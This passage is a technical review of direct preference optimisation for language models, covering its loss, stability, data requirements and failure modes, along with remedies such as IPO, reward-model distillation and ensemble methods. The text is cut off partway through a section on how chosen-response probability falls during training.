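# Data requirements and stability of direct preference optimisation for language models

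## What does direct preference optimisation learn from, and what counts as failure?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled better and the other worse. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), until then the main way of fitting a language model to human judgements. DPO needs little code and no text generation during training, but its results are less predictable than this simplicity suggests. Depending on the data and how long training runs, the same loss can improve a model, leave it no better, or damage it.

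### Preference pairs and the starting model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a response whose log probability rises by one nat becomes about 2.7 times as likely.

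A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The label may come from a person or another model. In the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, one of three that Rafailov and colleagues used in 2023, each of 170,000 dialogues ends in two model-written responses, and a human marked the preferred one. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains its models on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which various language models wrote four responses to each prompt and GPT-4 scored them. The paired version of UltraFeedback keeps the top-scoring response as chosen and one of the other three as rejected.

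DPO usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. DPO updates one copy of the SFT model and keeps another frozen as the reference model. The loss measures every change against this reference. When no SFT model existed, as with the Anthropic dialogues, Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone.

### How one loss replaces a reward model

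RLHF needs two more stages after SFT, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set beside the DPO formulas. In one stage, developers train a separate network, the reward model, to give each response a score $r(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The scores have to fit the labels under the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In the other stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

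$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same response. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the model in training generates, so it grows as the model drifts from the reference. $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises that drift.

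This objective has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference probabilities and reweights each response by its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute, and for that reason the solution looks useless at first. But one can turn the equation round and write the reward in terms of the model: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the language model and its reference:

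$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)\big],\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}.$$

The average now runs over the preference pairs in the dataset, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The quantity $m$ is the margin: how many more nats the chosen response has gained, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. (Many papers call $\beta m$ the reward margin, and $\beta$ times either log-ratio the implicit reward of that response.)

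Training moves the parameters against the gradient of this loss, which is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta m)\,(g_c-g_r)\big].$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises a quantity fastest. This direction is $g_c$ for the log-probability of the chosen response, $\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$, and $g_r$ for that of the rejected response. The term $g_c-g_r$ therefore pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ scales this push. It is near 1 for a pair that the model orders wrongly by a wide margin and near 0 for a pair that it already separates well. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

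In their tests on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, a model trained with the full DPO method beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

A common variant, length-normalised DPO, divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

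Beta values are not interchangeable between the summed and length-normalised forms of the loss. The 2023 paper used a default of 0.1 with summed log-probabilities, while *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses 5 in its length-normalised runs. For a 500-token response, dividing by length makes a beta of 5 equivalent to 0.01 on the summed scale.

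### A worked example

Take the standard loss with beta at 0.1, and a single pair at three points in training.

| Margin (nats) | Beta × margin | Loss | Sigmoid factor in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Every run begins in the top row. The model and its reference are then identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, whatever the quality of the pair. At a margin of 10 nats, the model has shifted the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 22,000, but the pair's weight in the gradient is still more than half its initial value. At 50 nats, the weight is about a seventy-fifth of its initial value. It never reaches zero, and *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that when all annotators agree on a pair, the margin that fits the labels exactly is infinite. With a larger beta, the loss falls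 faster as the margin grows. At 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, a margin of 10 nats already gives a loss of 0.007.

Very different changes in the model can produce the same margin, because the margin is a difference. If the chosen response gains 5 nats and the rejected response loses 5, the margin is 10. If the chosen response loses 20 nats and the rejected response loses 30, the margin is also 10. The loss is 0.313 and the sigmoid factor is 0.27 in both cases, so the loss does not distinguish between them, even though the model in the second case has become nearly 500 million times less likely to write the chosen response. Chosen responses can also become less likely in actual training. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on post-training, shows a run on a one-billion-parameter model in which the margin widens while the log-probability of the chosen responses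 drifts down.

### Where developers use DPO now

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows where DPO usually comes in training. After pretraining, the models go through SFT, then length-normalised DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that mostly come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). In one comparison on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the average over ten benchmarks was 70.1 after SFT and 72.7 after DPO. Reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1 after DPO, but only to 71.9 when the developers skipped DPO. These are single runs, so the smaller gaps deserve some caution.

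In a second experiment from the same work, the developers took the chosen responses from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much weaker relative, Qwen3 0.6B, without having a judge compare them. The average fell from 70.3 to 64.5 when they continued SFT on the chosen responses alone, but rose to 72.9 when they ran DPO on the pairs instead. Imitating the chosen responses no longer helped, so the useful signal came from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses.

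Lambert, who also worked on Olmo 3, lists SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 as other recent models whose training includes DPO or a close variant. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that laboratories with more engineering resources mostly get better results with other methods.

### Four outcomes that share one name

Papers use the terms "overfitting", "over-optimisation" and "collapse" loosely when a DPO run disappoints. For example, *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tests 16 DPO configurations on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. One configuration scores 0.01 on the banking tasks, which the paper calls overfitting. Another causes a severe drop in the airline and retail scores, which the paper calls catastrophic forgetting. The evidence in both cases is a benchmark score, which shows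 that the model became worse at the task but not whether it fitted its training pairs too closely.

Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a human or model judge picks the trained model's answer over a fixed alternative. Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, but the developer does not train on them.

| Outcome | What happens | What reveals it | What can look healthy meanwhile |
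|---|---|---|---|
| No gain over SFT | The model answers no better than its starting point | Benchmark score or win rate against the SFT model | Training loss, margin |
| Overfitting | The fit to training pairs improves while the fit to held-out pairs worsens | Held-out loss beside training loss | Training loss, margin on training pairs |
| Over-optimisation | The training objective keeps improving while answer quality falls | Win rate at successive checkpoints | Loss, margin, ranking accuracy |
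| Collapse | Output quality or diversity drops and stays low | Generated text, benchmark score, a diversity measure | Margin, ranking accuracy on held-out data |

The training loss falls even when DPO doesn't improve the model, so the lack of a gain is easy to overlook. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier open recipe, tested standard DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO, a variant without a reference model. Only length-normalised DPO beat the SFT checkpoint's average score of 55.7. An average can also hide declines on individual tests. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for direct answers rose from 65.1 to 79.6 on a mathematics benchmark but fell from 20.0 to 18.8 on a coding benchmark, so whether DPO helped depends partly on which tests are used.

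Overfitting and over-optimisation are harder to distinguish. The older idea of over-optimisation comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and optimised a language model against the second. Enough of this optimisation could lower the language model's score under the gold model. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and the 2023 DPO paper left open whether a slight drop in its win rates late in training was the same phenomenon.

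Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied this question using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, seven values of beta, and GPT-4 as the judge of summaries. As models moved further from the reference, win rates rose and then fell. Under the weakest constraints, the best checkpoint came only a quarter of the way through the first epoch (one full pass over the data). The decline therefore began well before any pair was repeated, so repetition cannot explain it. Among DPO runs, loss and pair-ranking accuracy had little or no relation to win rate. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) similarly plots win rate under a gold reward model against KL divergence over two epochs.

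Although held-out loss is the right measure of overfitting, it is a poor basis for choosing the checkpoint at which to stop training. In runs on UltraFeedback, Barla and colleagues compared each epoch's checkpoint with the SFT model on 805 prompts. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the best win rate, and higher held-out losses went with better win rates. So a model can overfit, as the table defines it, while its answers are still improving. The study used only one dataset, one random seed and a language model as judge, but its result agrees with the weak link between loss and win rate in the 2024 study.

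A model can rank held-out responses almost perfectly and still generate useless text. *ECHO* (2026) reports a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters that learned to rank lists of four driving responses using the Plackett–Luce loss, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists. The model put the right response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, but its own output had degenerated into endless repetition of one meaningless token, "textt". Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed in the same way. Because the experiment used a four-way ranking loss on narrow data, that proportion is weak evidence of how often ordinary DPO runs collapse.

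Other work uses "collapse" for something much milder, a loss of variety in a model's answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measures this variety in two model lines, Think and Instruct, that pass through the same three training stages. The Think line lost its diversity during SFT, which left DPO little to remove, while the Instruct line kept some until DPO narrowed it sharply. The largest loss of diversity in meaning was in summarisation, where quality also rose considerably. That trade might be acceptable for a summariser, but the same narrowing would be more worrying in creative writing.

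Evidence conflicts on the remaining measurement, the log-probability of the chosen responses. In the customer-service experiments, whether the chosen responses had gained or lost probability relative to the reference was a better guide to the right checkpoint than margin or accuracy. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that win rates at first improved as the chosen responses lost probability, and argued that some loss is expected when SFT has already fitted the model to those responses. The tasks may explain the difference, since a forum post has many good summaries and a booking system accepts few correct calls, but neither study tested this. A fall in the chosen log-probability is best treated as a reason to look at the model's answers, not as a failure in itself.

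### Pairs, prompts and steps

In this literature, "amount of data" can mean the number of preference pairs, the number of unique prompts among them, or the number of optimiser steps (updates to the model's parameters). The number of steps is the number of pairs times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size (the number of pairs used in each update).

A dataset can have many more preference pairs than unique prompts. In the film-review experiment in the 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues used 25,000 review openings as prompts and sampled four completions for each. Four completions form six possible pairs, so the dataset held 150,000 pairs. At the paper's default batch size of 64, one epoch takes about 2,340 steps. A dataset of 150,000 prompts with one pair each would take the same number of steps but include six times as many different prompts.

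The number of training steps also depends on batch size, so more pairs don't always mean more steps. One of the runs in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* uses 24,000 pairs in batches of 8, which makes 3,000 steps per epoch. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for direct answers trained on about 260,000 pairs in batches of 128, or roughly 2,030 steps. The first run would therefore update its model more often in one epoch, with less than a tenth of the pairs. The size of each step also matters, and it depends on the learning rate. Ettinger and colleagues used a rate of 0.000001 for the Olmo 3 model and a rate about twelve times smaller for its reasoning counterpart. When *ECHO* updated all of a model's parameters, the timing of collapse tracked the sum of the learning rates over training, which suggests that the total movement of the parameters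 is a better measure than the number of steps.

The distinction affects how to interpret almost any experiment on data size. A researcher who doubles the number of pairs and still trains for one epoch at the same batch size also doubles the number of steps. If the new pairs come from new prompts, the number of prompts grows as well. Any of the three could then explain a change in results, and identifying which one requires a comparison that holds the other two fixed.

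## Why can a finite set of pairs push the model too far?

The number of judgements per pair matters, as do the numbers of pairs, prompts and steps. Many preference datasets have only one judgement per pair, which causes a problem for the DPO loss.

### One label, no finite optimum

Suppose four annotators compare the same two responses and three of them prefer the first. Averaged over their labels, the DPO loss is

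$$-\tfrac{3}{4}\log\sigma(\beta m)-\tfrac{1}{4}\log\sigma(-\beta m),$$

which is lowest where $\sigma(\beta m)=3/4$, or $\beta m=\ln 3$. With beta at 0.1 the best margin is about 11 nats, and with beta at 0.2 it is 5.5. The dissenting label pulls the other way, and beta decides where the two sides balance.

If only one of the three favourable labels is kept, no finite margin is optimal, as with any unanimous vote. This is true whether beta is 0.01 or 10, so beta no longer limits how far the best-fitting model departs from its reference. Extra annotators help less than one might expect. If three people in four would prefer the first response, a panel of four is still unanimous about 32% of the time. A lone annotator sides with the minority a quarter of the time, and the loss then keeps falling as the margin grows in the wrong direction.

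RLHF learns from the same labels, but DPO is more vulnerable to this problem. Azar and colleagues, who raised it in 2023, attributed the difference to DPO's lack of a separate reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) restates their argument that fitting a separate reward function is an important source of regularisation, and that a model trained without one can become deterministic, with all its probability on a single response. Developers can regularise a reward model or stop its training early, so in practice its scores stay finite, and the KL penalty weighs a finite reward against drift from the reference model. In DPO the reward is the model's own log-ratio, which the loss does not bound.

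### A finite target and its price

As a remedy, Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the reward with a probability of winning. The model maximises the chance that its response beats one from a fixed comparison model, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. This probability cannot exceed 1, whereas the Bradley–Terry reward gap is infinite when one response is certain to win. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes DPO's over-optimisation to its unbounded reward, which can dominate the KL term. The optimal IPO model multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{w/\beta}$, where $w$ is the response's average chance of winning, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Since $w$ lies between 0 and 1, no margin can exceed $1/\beta$.

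On a fixed dataset the objective turns into a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

The IPO gradient changes sign at the target margin, so training reduces any margin above the target. With beta at 0.1, the target is 5 nats, or −5 if the label is reversed. DPO and IPO have very different optima for the same labels.

| Votes for the first response | Best margin under DPO (nats) | Best margin under IPO (nats) |
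|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 11 | 2.5 |
| 4 of 4 | No finite value | 5 |
| 1 of 1 | No finite value | 5 |

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, reports that Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on a synthetic bandit, a choice among a few fixed options with no prompt. DPO was prone to overfitting, which IPO avoided. However, a bandit is very different from a language model, and IPO's finite target has drawbacks.

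With one label per pair, every pair gets the same target, say 5 nats, whether it compares a correct proof with gibberish or two nearly equal responses. As *Margin Adaptive DPO* observes, this amplifies the training signal on hard pairs and damps it on easy ones. The target is also relative to the reference model, which may already rank the pair wrongly. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 8 nats, a perfect fit to a 5-nat target leaves the trained model favouring it by 3. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a perfect fit guarantees correct rankings only if the target exceeds the reference model's error on every pair. A developer can raise the target by lowering beta, but that also loosens the restraint on all the other pairs.

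Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, also found that more evidence for a preference can make IPO learn it less strongly. Suppose response B beats A and C beats B, and IPO's target gap for each pair is 5 nats. IPO then places C 10 nats above A. Adding the consistent comparison that C beats A shrinks that gap to about 6.7 nats in the best fit, because the new pair has a 5-nat target of its own.

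IPO also shares a weakness with DPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both can still fall.

### Probability on responses that nobody compared

Fisch and colleagues proved that the margin can become infinite without the model becoming confident in the chosen response. They assume that there are no prompts, that every response occurs in only one pair, and that the model has a separate adjustable parameter for each response. Under these assumptions, for any beta above zero, the margin of every training pair goes to infinity at the global optimum. A model is optimal if and only if every rejected response has zero probability and every chosen response has a probability above zero.

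How much probability the chosen responses keep makes no difference, so the optimal models include some that give almost all their probability to responses that never appear in the training data and almost none to the chosen ones. Beta can slow the approach to these optimal models, but in the paper's words it "cannot alter the final destination". This is an unusual kind of overfitting, because the model need not reproduce its training responses.

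In a simple example with three possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of one third. Beta is 0.1, and the dataset holds only one pair, which doesn't include the third response.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | Margin (nats) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moderate | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.56 |
| Runaway | One in a million | One in a trillion | Nearly 1 | 13.8 | 0.22 |
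| Confident | Nearly 1 | One in a million | One in a million | 13.8 | 0.22 |

Most people would choose the moderate model over the runaway one, which almost never writes the response the annotator preferred. But the runaway model's loss is less than half the moderate model's. The confident model has the same loss as the runaway one, because both make the preferred response a million times more likely than the rejected one.

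Adding a pair in which the unseen response loses to the chosen one fixes the example, because the runaway model's average loss then rises to 0.91 while the moderate model's stays at 0.56. This is easy with only three responses, but a real prompt has an enormous number of possible answers, and no dataset can compare more than a few of them.

### From the theorem to a real network

The assumption that pairs are disjoint is realistic. Responses to different prompts don't compete with each other, so a dataset with one pair per prompt almost always satisfies it. Datasets with several responses per prompt violate it, since a middling response may win one comparison and lose another. Even then, the margins can grow without bound as long as the labels agree with some ranking, because all the gaps in that ranking can grow together. Only contradictory labels, such as a split vote or a cycle, limit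 this growth.

The assumption that each response has its own parameter is less realistic. A language model generates all its responses with the same weights, so an update that favours one answer changes the probability of many others. Sharing weights can help, because good answers outside the dataset may become more likely along with the chosen one. But Fisch and colleagues showed that this isn't guaranteed, using a bag-of-words model, which draws each word independently from one shared distribution.

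Suppose such a model knows four words, all equally likely at first, and trains on "the cat sat" as chosen and "the dog sat" as rejected. The shared words cancel, so training raises "cat", lowers "dog" and does nothing else. The chosen sentence starts with a probability of 1.6% and climbs to 2.2%, but then "cat" begins to crowd out the other words. By the time the margin reaches 10 nats, the chosen sentence has fallen to about 0.004% and "cat cat cat" has 96%. The proof covers equal-length pairs in general, and the decline is faster when the two responses are similar. Real language models attend to word order and context, so the example shows only that sharing parameters is no safeguard in itself. (Losses of this sort in real models go by the names of likelihood displacement and the squeezing effect.)

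The remaining assumption, that training reaches the optimum, fails in every run because the optimum lies at infinity. The practical question is therefore how far the margin grows before training ends.

### What beta does during training

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, works this out for a single pair under plain gradient descent. Each step widens the margin by about $\eta g^2\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the parameters. If $g$ stays constant, the margin after $T$ steps satisfies

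$$m+\frac{e^{\beta m}-1}{\beta}=\eta g^2\beta T.$$

Once $\beta m$ is large, the exponential dominates and the margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With $\beta = 0.1$, increasing the margin by another 23 nats takes about ten times as many steps as the run has already had.

Steps this small eventually disappear in the noise of training, or the learning rate decays, or the run simply ends. Kruzhilov folds all of this into one tolerance, $\tau$, and treats a pair as finished when the size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin, $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, falls below it. That gives a ceiling for the margin of one pair:

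$$m_{\max}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right),\qquad \beta>2\tau.$$

The ceiling peaks when beta is about 4.6 times the tolerance $\tau$, then declines as beta grows. On the usual account, a smaller beta always allows more drift because it loosens the tie to the reference model. The ceiling follows a different pattern because beta has two roles. In the statistical model, beta sets how sharply a margin $m$ translates into a predicted preference, $\sigma(\beta m)$. Here it represents the strength of the KL penalty divided by the noise in the annotators' judgements, and the labels determine only this ratio. In optimisation, beta multiplies every gradient, so a small beta also makes the updates small. When beta is below $2\tau$, the gradient is under the tolerance from the first step and the model hardly moves.

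To test this, Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a dataset with about 36,000 training pairs, for six epochs at each of 14 values of beta. The learning rate was the same throughout. The table shows results for five of those values, each measured at the checkpoint that best predicted held-out preferences.

| Beta | Mean held-out margin (nats) | One-pair ceiling (nats) | KL from reference, per token |
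|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 | None: beta below 2τ | 0.04 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 429 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 269 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 22 | 63 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 21 | 0.01 |

Both the margin and the KL divergence rise and then fall, as the analysis predicts. The size of the ceiling is weaker evidence for the analysis, because Kruzhilov estimated the tolerance (about 0.0006) from the same runs. The mean margins lie well below the ceiling, but the ceiling describes a single pair in isolation, whereas the mean covers about 1,900 pairs with very unequal margins.

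The same equations give the time a pair needs to reach its ceiling, which for large beta is roughly $1/(\eta g^2\beta\tau)$ steps. Using gradients measured at the start of training, Kruzhilov estimates that six epochs were just enough when beta was about 0.027, but offers this only as an order of magnitude. At 0.0025, where the model moved furthest, the full formula implies that a pair needed four to eight times as much training as the run provided. So at small beta the margin seems to have stayed finite because training ended, while at large beta the gradient faded first. At the common setting of 0.1, the tolerance from these runs implies a ceiling of about 50 nats, far above the 11 nats that a three-to-one vote would justify.

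The double role of beta also makes the loss a poor measure of how far a model has moved. The loss depends only on the product of beta and the margin, so halving beta and doubling the margin leaves it unchanged. Kruzhilov trained the Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback with beta at 0.01, and again with beta at 0.02 and half the learning rate, using four random seeds for each. From the end of the first epoch onward, the held-out losses differed by at most 0.005. After six epochs, the KL divergence was 0.81 nats per token with the lower beta and 0.28 with the higher. The model that had moved further won 48.6% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, after a correction for length, while the model that had stayed closer won 62.4%. This is fairly direct evidence that training on the same pairs to nearly the same loss can push a model too far. The judge was a 14-billion-parameter model, but the closer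 model also scored about two points higher on a benchmark with automatic checks.

Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by beta so that beta no longer changes the size of the updates. This makes runs easier to compare and tune, but the optimum is still at an infinite margin. The experiments used small models trained through low-rank adapters (small added weight matrices, with the original weights frozen), and the effect was clearest with plain gradient descent. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which most developers use, rescale the gradient themselves and hide much of beta's effect on update size unless beta is very small.

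### Matching a reward model instead of a label

If single labels cause the trouble, one answer is to replace them with something finite. Fisch and colleagues bring the reward model back for this purpose but keep the rest of training as simple as in DPO. They first fit a reward model $r$ to the preference pairs, then train the language model to reproduce its score differences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta m\big)^2\Big],$$

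where $m$ is now the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$. The target margin is the reward gap divided by beta, so it is finite and, unlike IPO's, can differ from pair to pair. The reward model can also draw on other pairs. If it has learned from similar comparisons that such a preference holds three times in four, the gap is $\ln 3$ and the target is 11 nats, even though this particular pair carries only one label.

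The paper proves that this loss recovers the exact RLHF optimum for the reward model in use, provided the training data can include every possible pair of responses. With partial coverage, the loss still fixes only probability ratios, and a model that gives the chosen response a probability of one in a million can fit it perfectly. The pessimistic version therefore adds a second penalty, the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ over the reference model's own responses. This penalty grows rapidly when the trained model gives very low probability to responses the reference model would produce. In the three-response example, it is 0.93 for the moderate model and 12.7 for the runaway one, whereas the usual KL divergence barely distinguishes them, at 0.70 and 1.10.

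In their main experiment, Fisch and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and relabelled all the pairs with it. They also used the oracle to score the final models, so the true preferences were known exactly. From the relabelled data they drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. They then trained the same small PaLM 2 model for 10,000 steps with DPO, IPO and several versions of distillation. The oracle tended to score longer summaries higher. When the training set went against this tendency, with the longer summary winning in half the pairs or fewer, all the distilled models beat both DPO and IPO. The best of them was generally distilled from an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time,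 distilling from a single reward model worked best.

Without an artificial bias, little of this advantage remained. On the Anthropic helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, the ensemble version won 65.8% of comparisons against the SFT model and DPO won 64.2%. Head to head, the ensemble version beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%, while distillation from a single reward model tied with DPO at 48.2% each. The experiments support distillation mainly as a protection against skewed data. They did not test whether it stops probability from moving to unseen responses in a large model. Adding the opposite KL penalty to ordinary DPO, without distillation, did not improve on the distilled versions.

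### Keeping only what several models agree on

Barla and colleagues rely on disagreement between models instead of a reward model. Their method, PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization), splits the pairs into $L$ separate subsets and trains one low-rank adapter on each, using a DPO loss with a small constant added inside the sigmoid. The final model gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability any member gives it, apart from a correction for each member and prompt. An odd response therefore stays unlikely if one member has drifted towards it but another has not. The method is weak against drift that all the members share, which is conceivable because they start from the same weights.

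The paper backs this with a guarantee. On the RLHF objective with the true reward, PEPO falls short of any comparison model $\pi^*$, with high probability, by no more than about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{A}|^2}{N}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of possible prompts and responses, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The term $C^*$ measures how well the data cover what $\pi^*$ would write. It is the sum of $\pi^*(y\mid x)^2/\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)$ over responses, averaged over prompts, with $\pi_{\text{data}}$ the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset.

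Bounds for DPO contain the same sum, but for the worst-covered model possible. In one of the paper's toy problems, the data contain three responses with frequencies of 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03, and the second is the best. $C^*$ is about 1.1 for a model that always gives the best response and 33 for one that always gives the rarest. PEPO's guarantee against the best model depends on the first figure and DPO's on the second, which formalises the worry about responses that nobody compared. Earlier variants of DPO had similar guarantees, but only when the developer knew $\pi_{\text{data}}$ or had a model close to it. This is impossible with UltraFeedback because its responses come partly from proprietary models.

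The bound is useless for predicting how many pairs a language model needs, because $|\mathcal{A}|$ counts every possible response. It applies to the tabular case, where each response has its own parameter, and it restricts the members to bounded margins in advance. The theory also differs from the method that Barla and colleagues ran. In the proof, the constant inside the sigmoid depends on the votes, so that a response with three wins out of four counts as having three out of six. In the experiments, the constant is always 0.1, which leaves each member's optimal margin infinite, so the minimum over members has to limit the margin. Even with one prompt, three responses and 95% confidence, the theorem requires 19 members, while the experiments use between two and four.

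The results are nevertheless good. On UltraFeedback, each method's best epoch gave these win rates against the SFT model, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as judge. The two comparison methods, χ²PO and SFT+DPO, are earlier attempts at the same problem. χ²PO adds a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model, and SFT+DPO adds an imitation term to the loss.

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | SFT+DPO |
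|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's win rates also held up over repeated epochs, while DPO's fell. Each figure comes from a single random seed, but most of the gaps are several times the standard error of about 1.5 points.

One drawback is that each member learns from only a fraction of the pairs. On the two 7-billion-parameter models, Barla and colleagues got worse results with more than two members. Exact sampling from the combined model is also slow, because it means generating a response from one member and rejecting it if the others assign it too low a probability. Rejections became so common as training went on that answering the 805 test prompts took about 80 hours on one GPU. A faster approximation, which takes the minimum token by token, needed about an hour and a quarter. With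 either method, the developer ends up with several adapters and a rule for combining them, and has no single model to train further. That rules PEPO out for a recipe like Olmo 3's, where reinforcement learning follows DPO.

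## Where does the probability go when training goes wrong?

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so the chosen response can have a probability near zero at the optimum. In practice, training stops well before that point, but the chosen response often loses probability anyway because each update changes weights that the model uses for all responses. Where the lost probability goes depends on the model and the preference pairs.

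### How both responses can fall while the margin grows

Take one pair and one small training step. The step moves the parameters along $g_c-g_r$, the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected one. A response's log-probability then changes by roughly the dot product of its own gradient with that step. If $w$ stands for the learning rate times beta times the sigmoid factor,

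$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_c)\approx w\big(|g_c|^2-g_c\cdot g_r\big),\qquad \Delta m\approx w\,|g_c-g_r|^2 .$$

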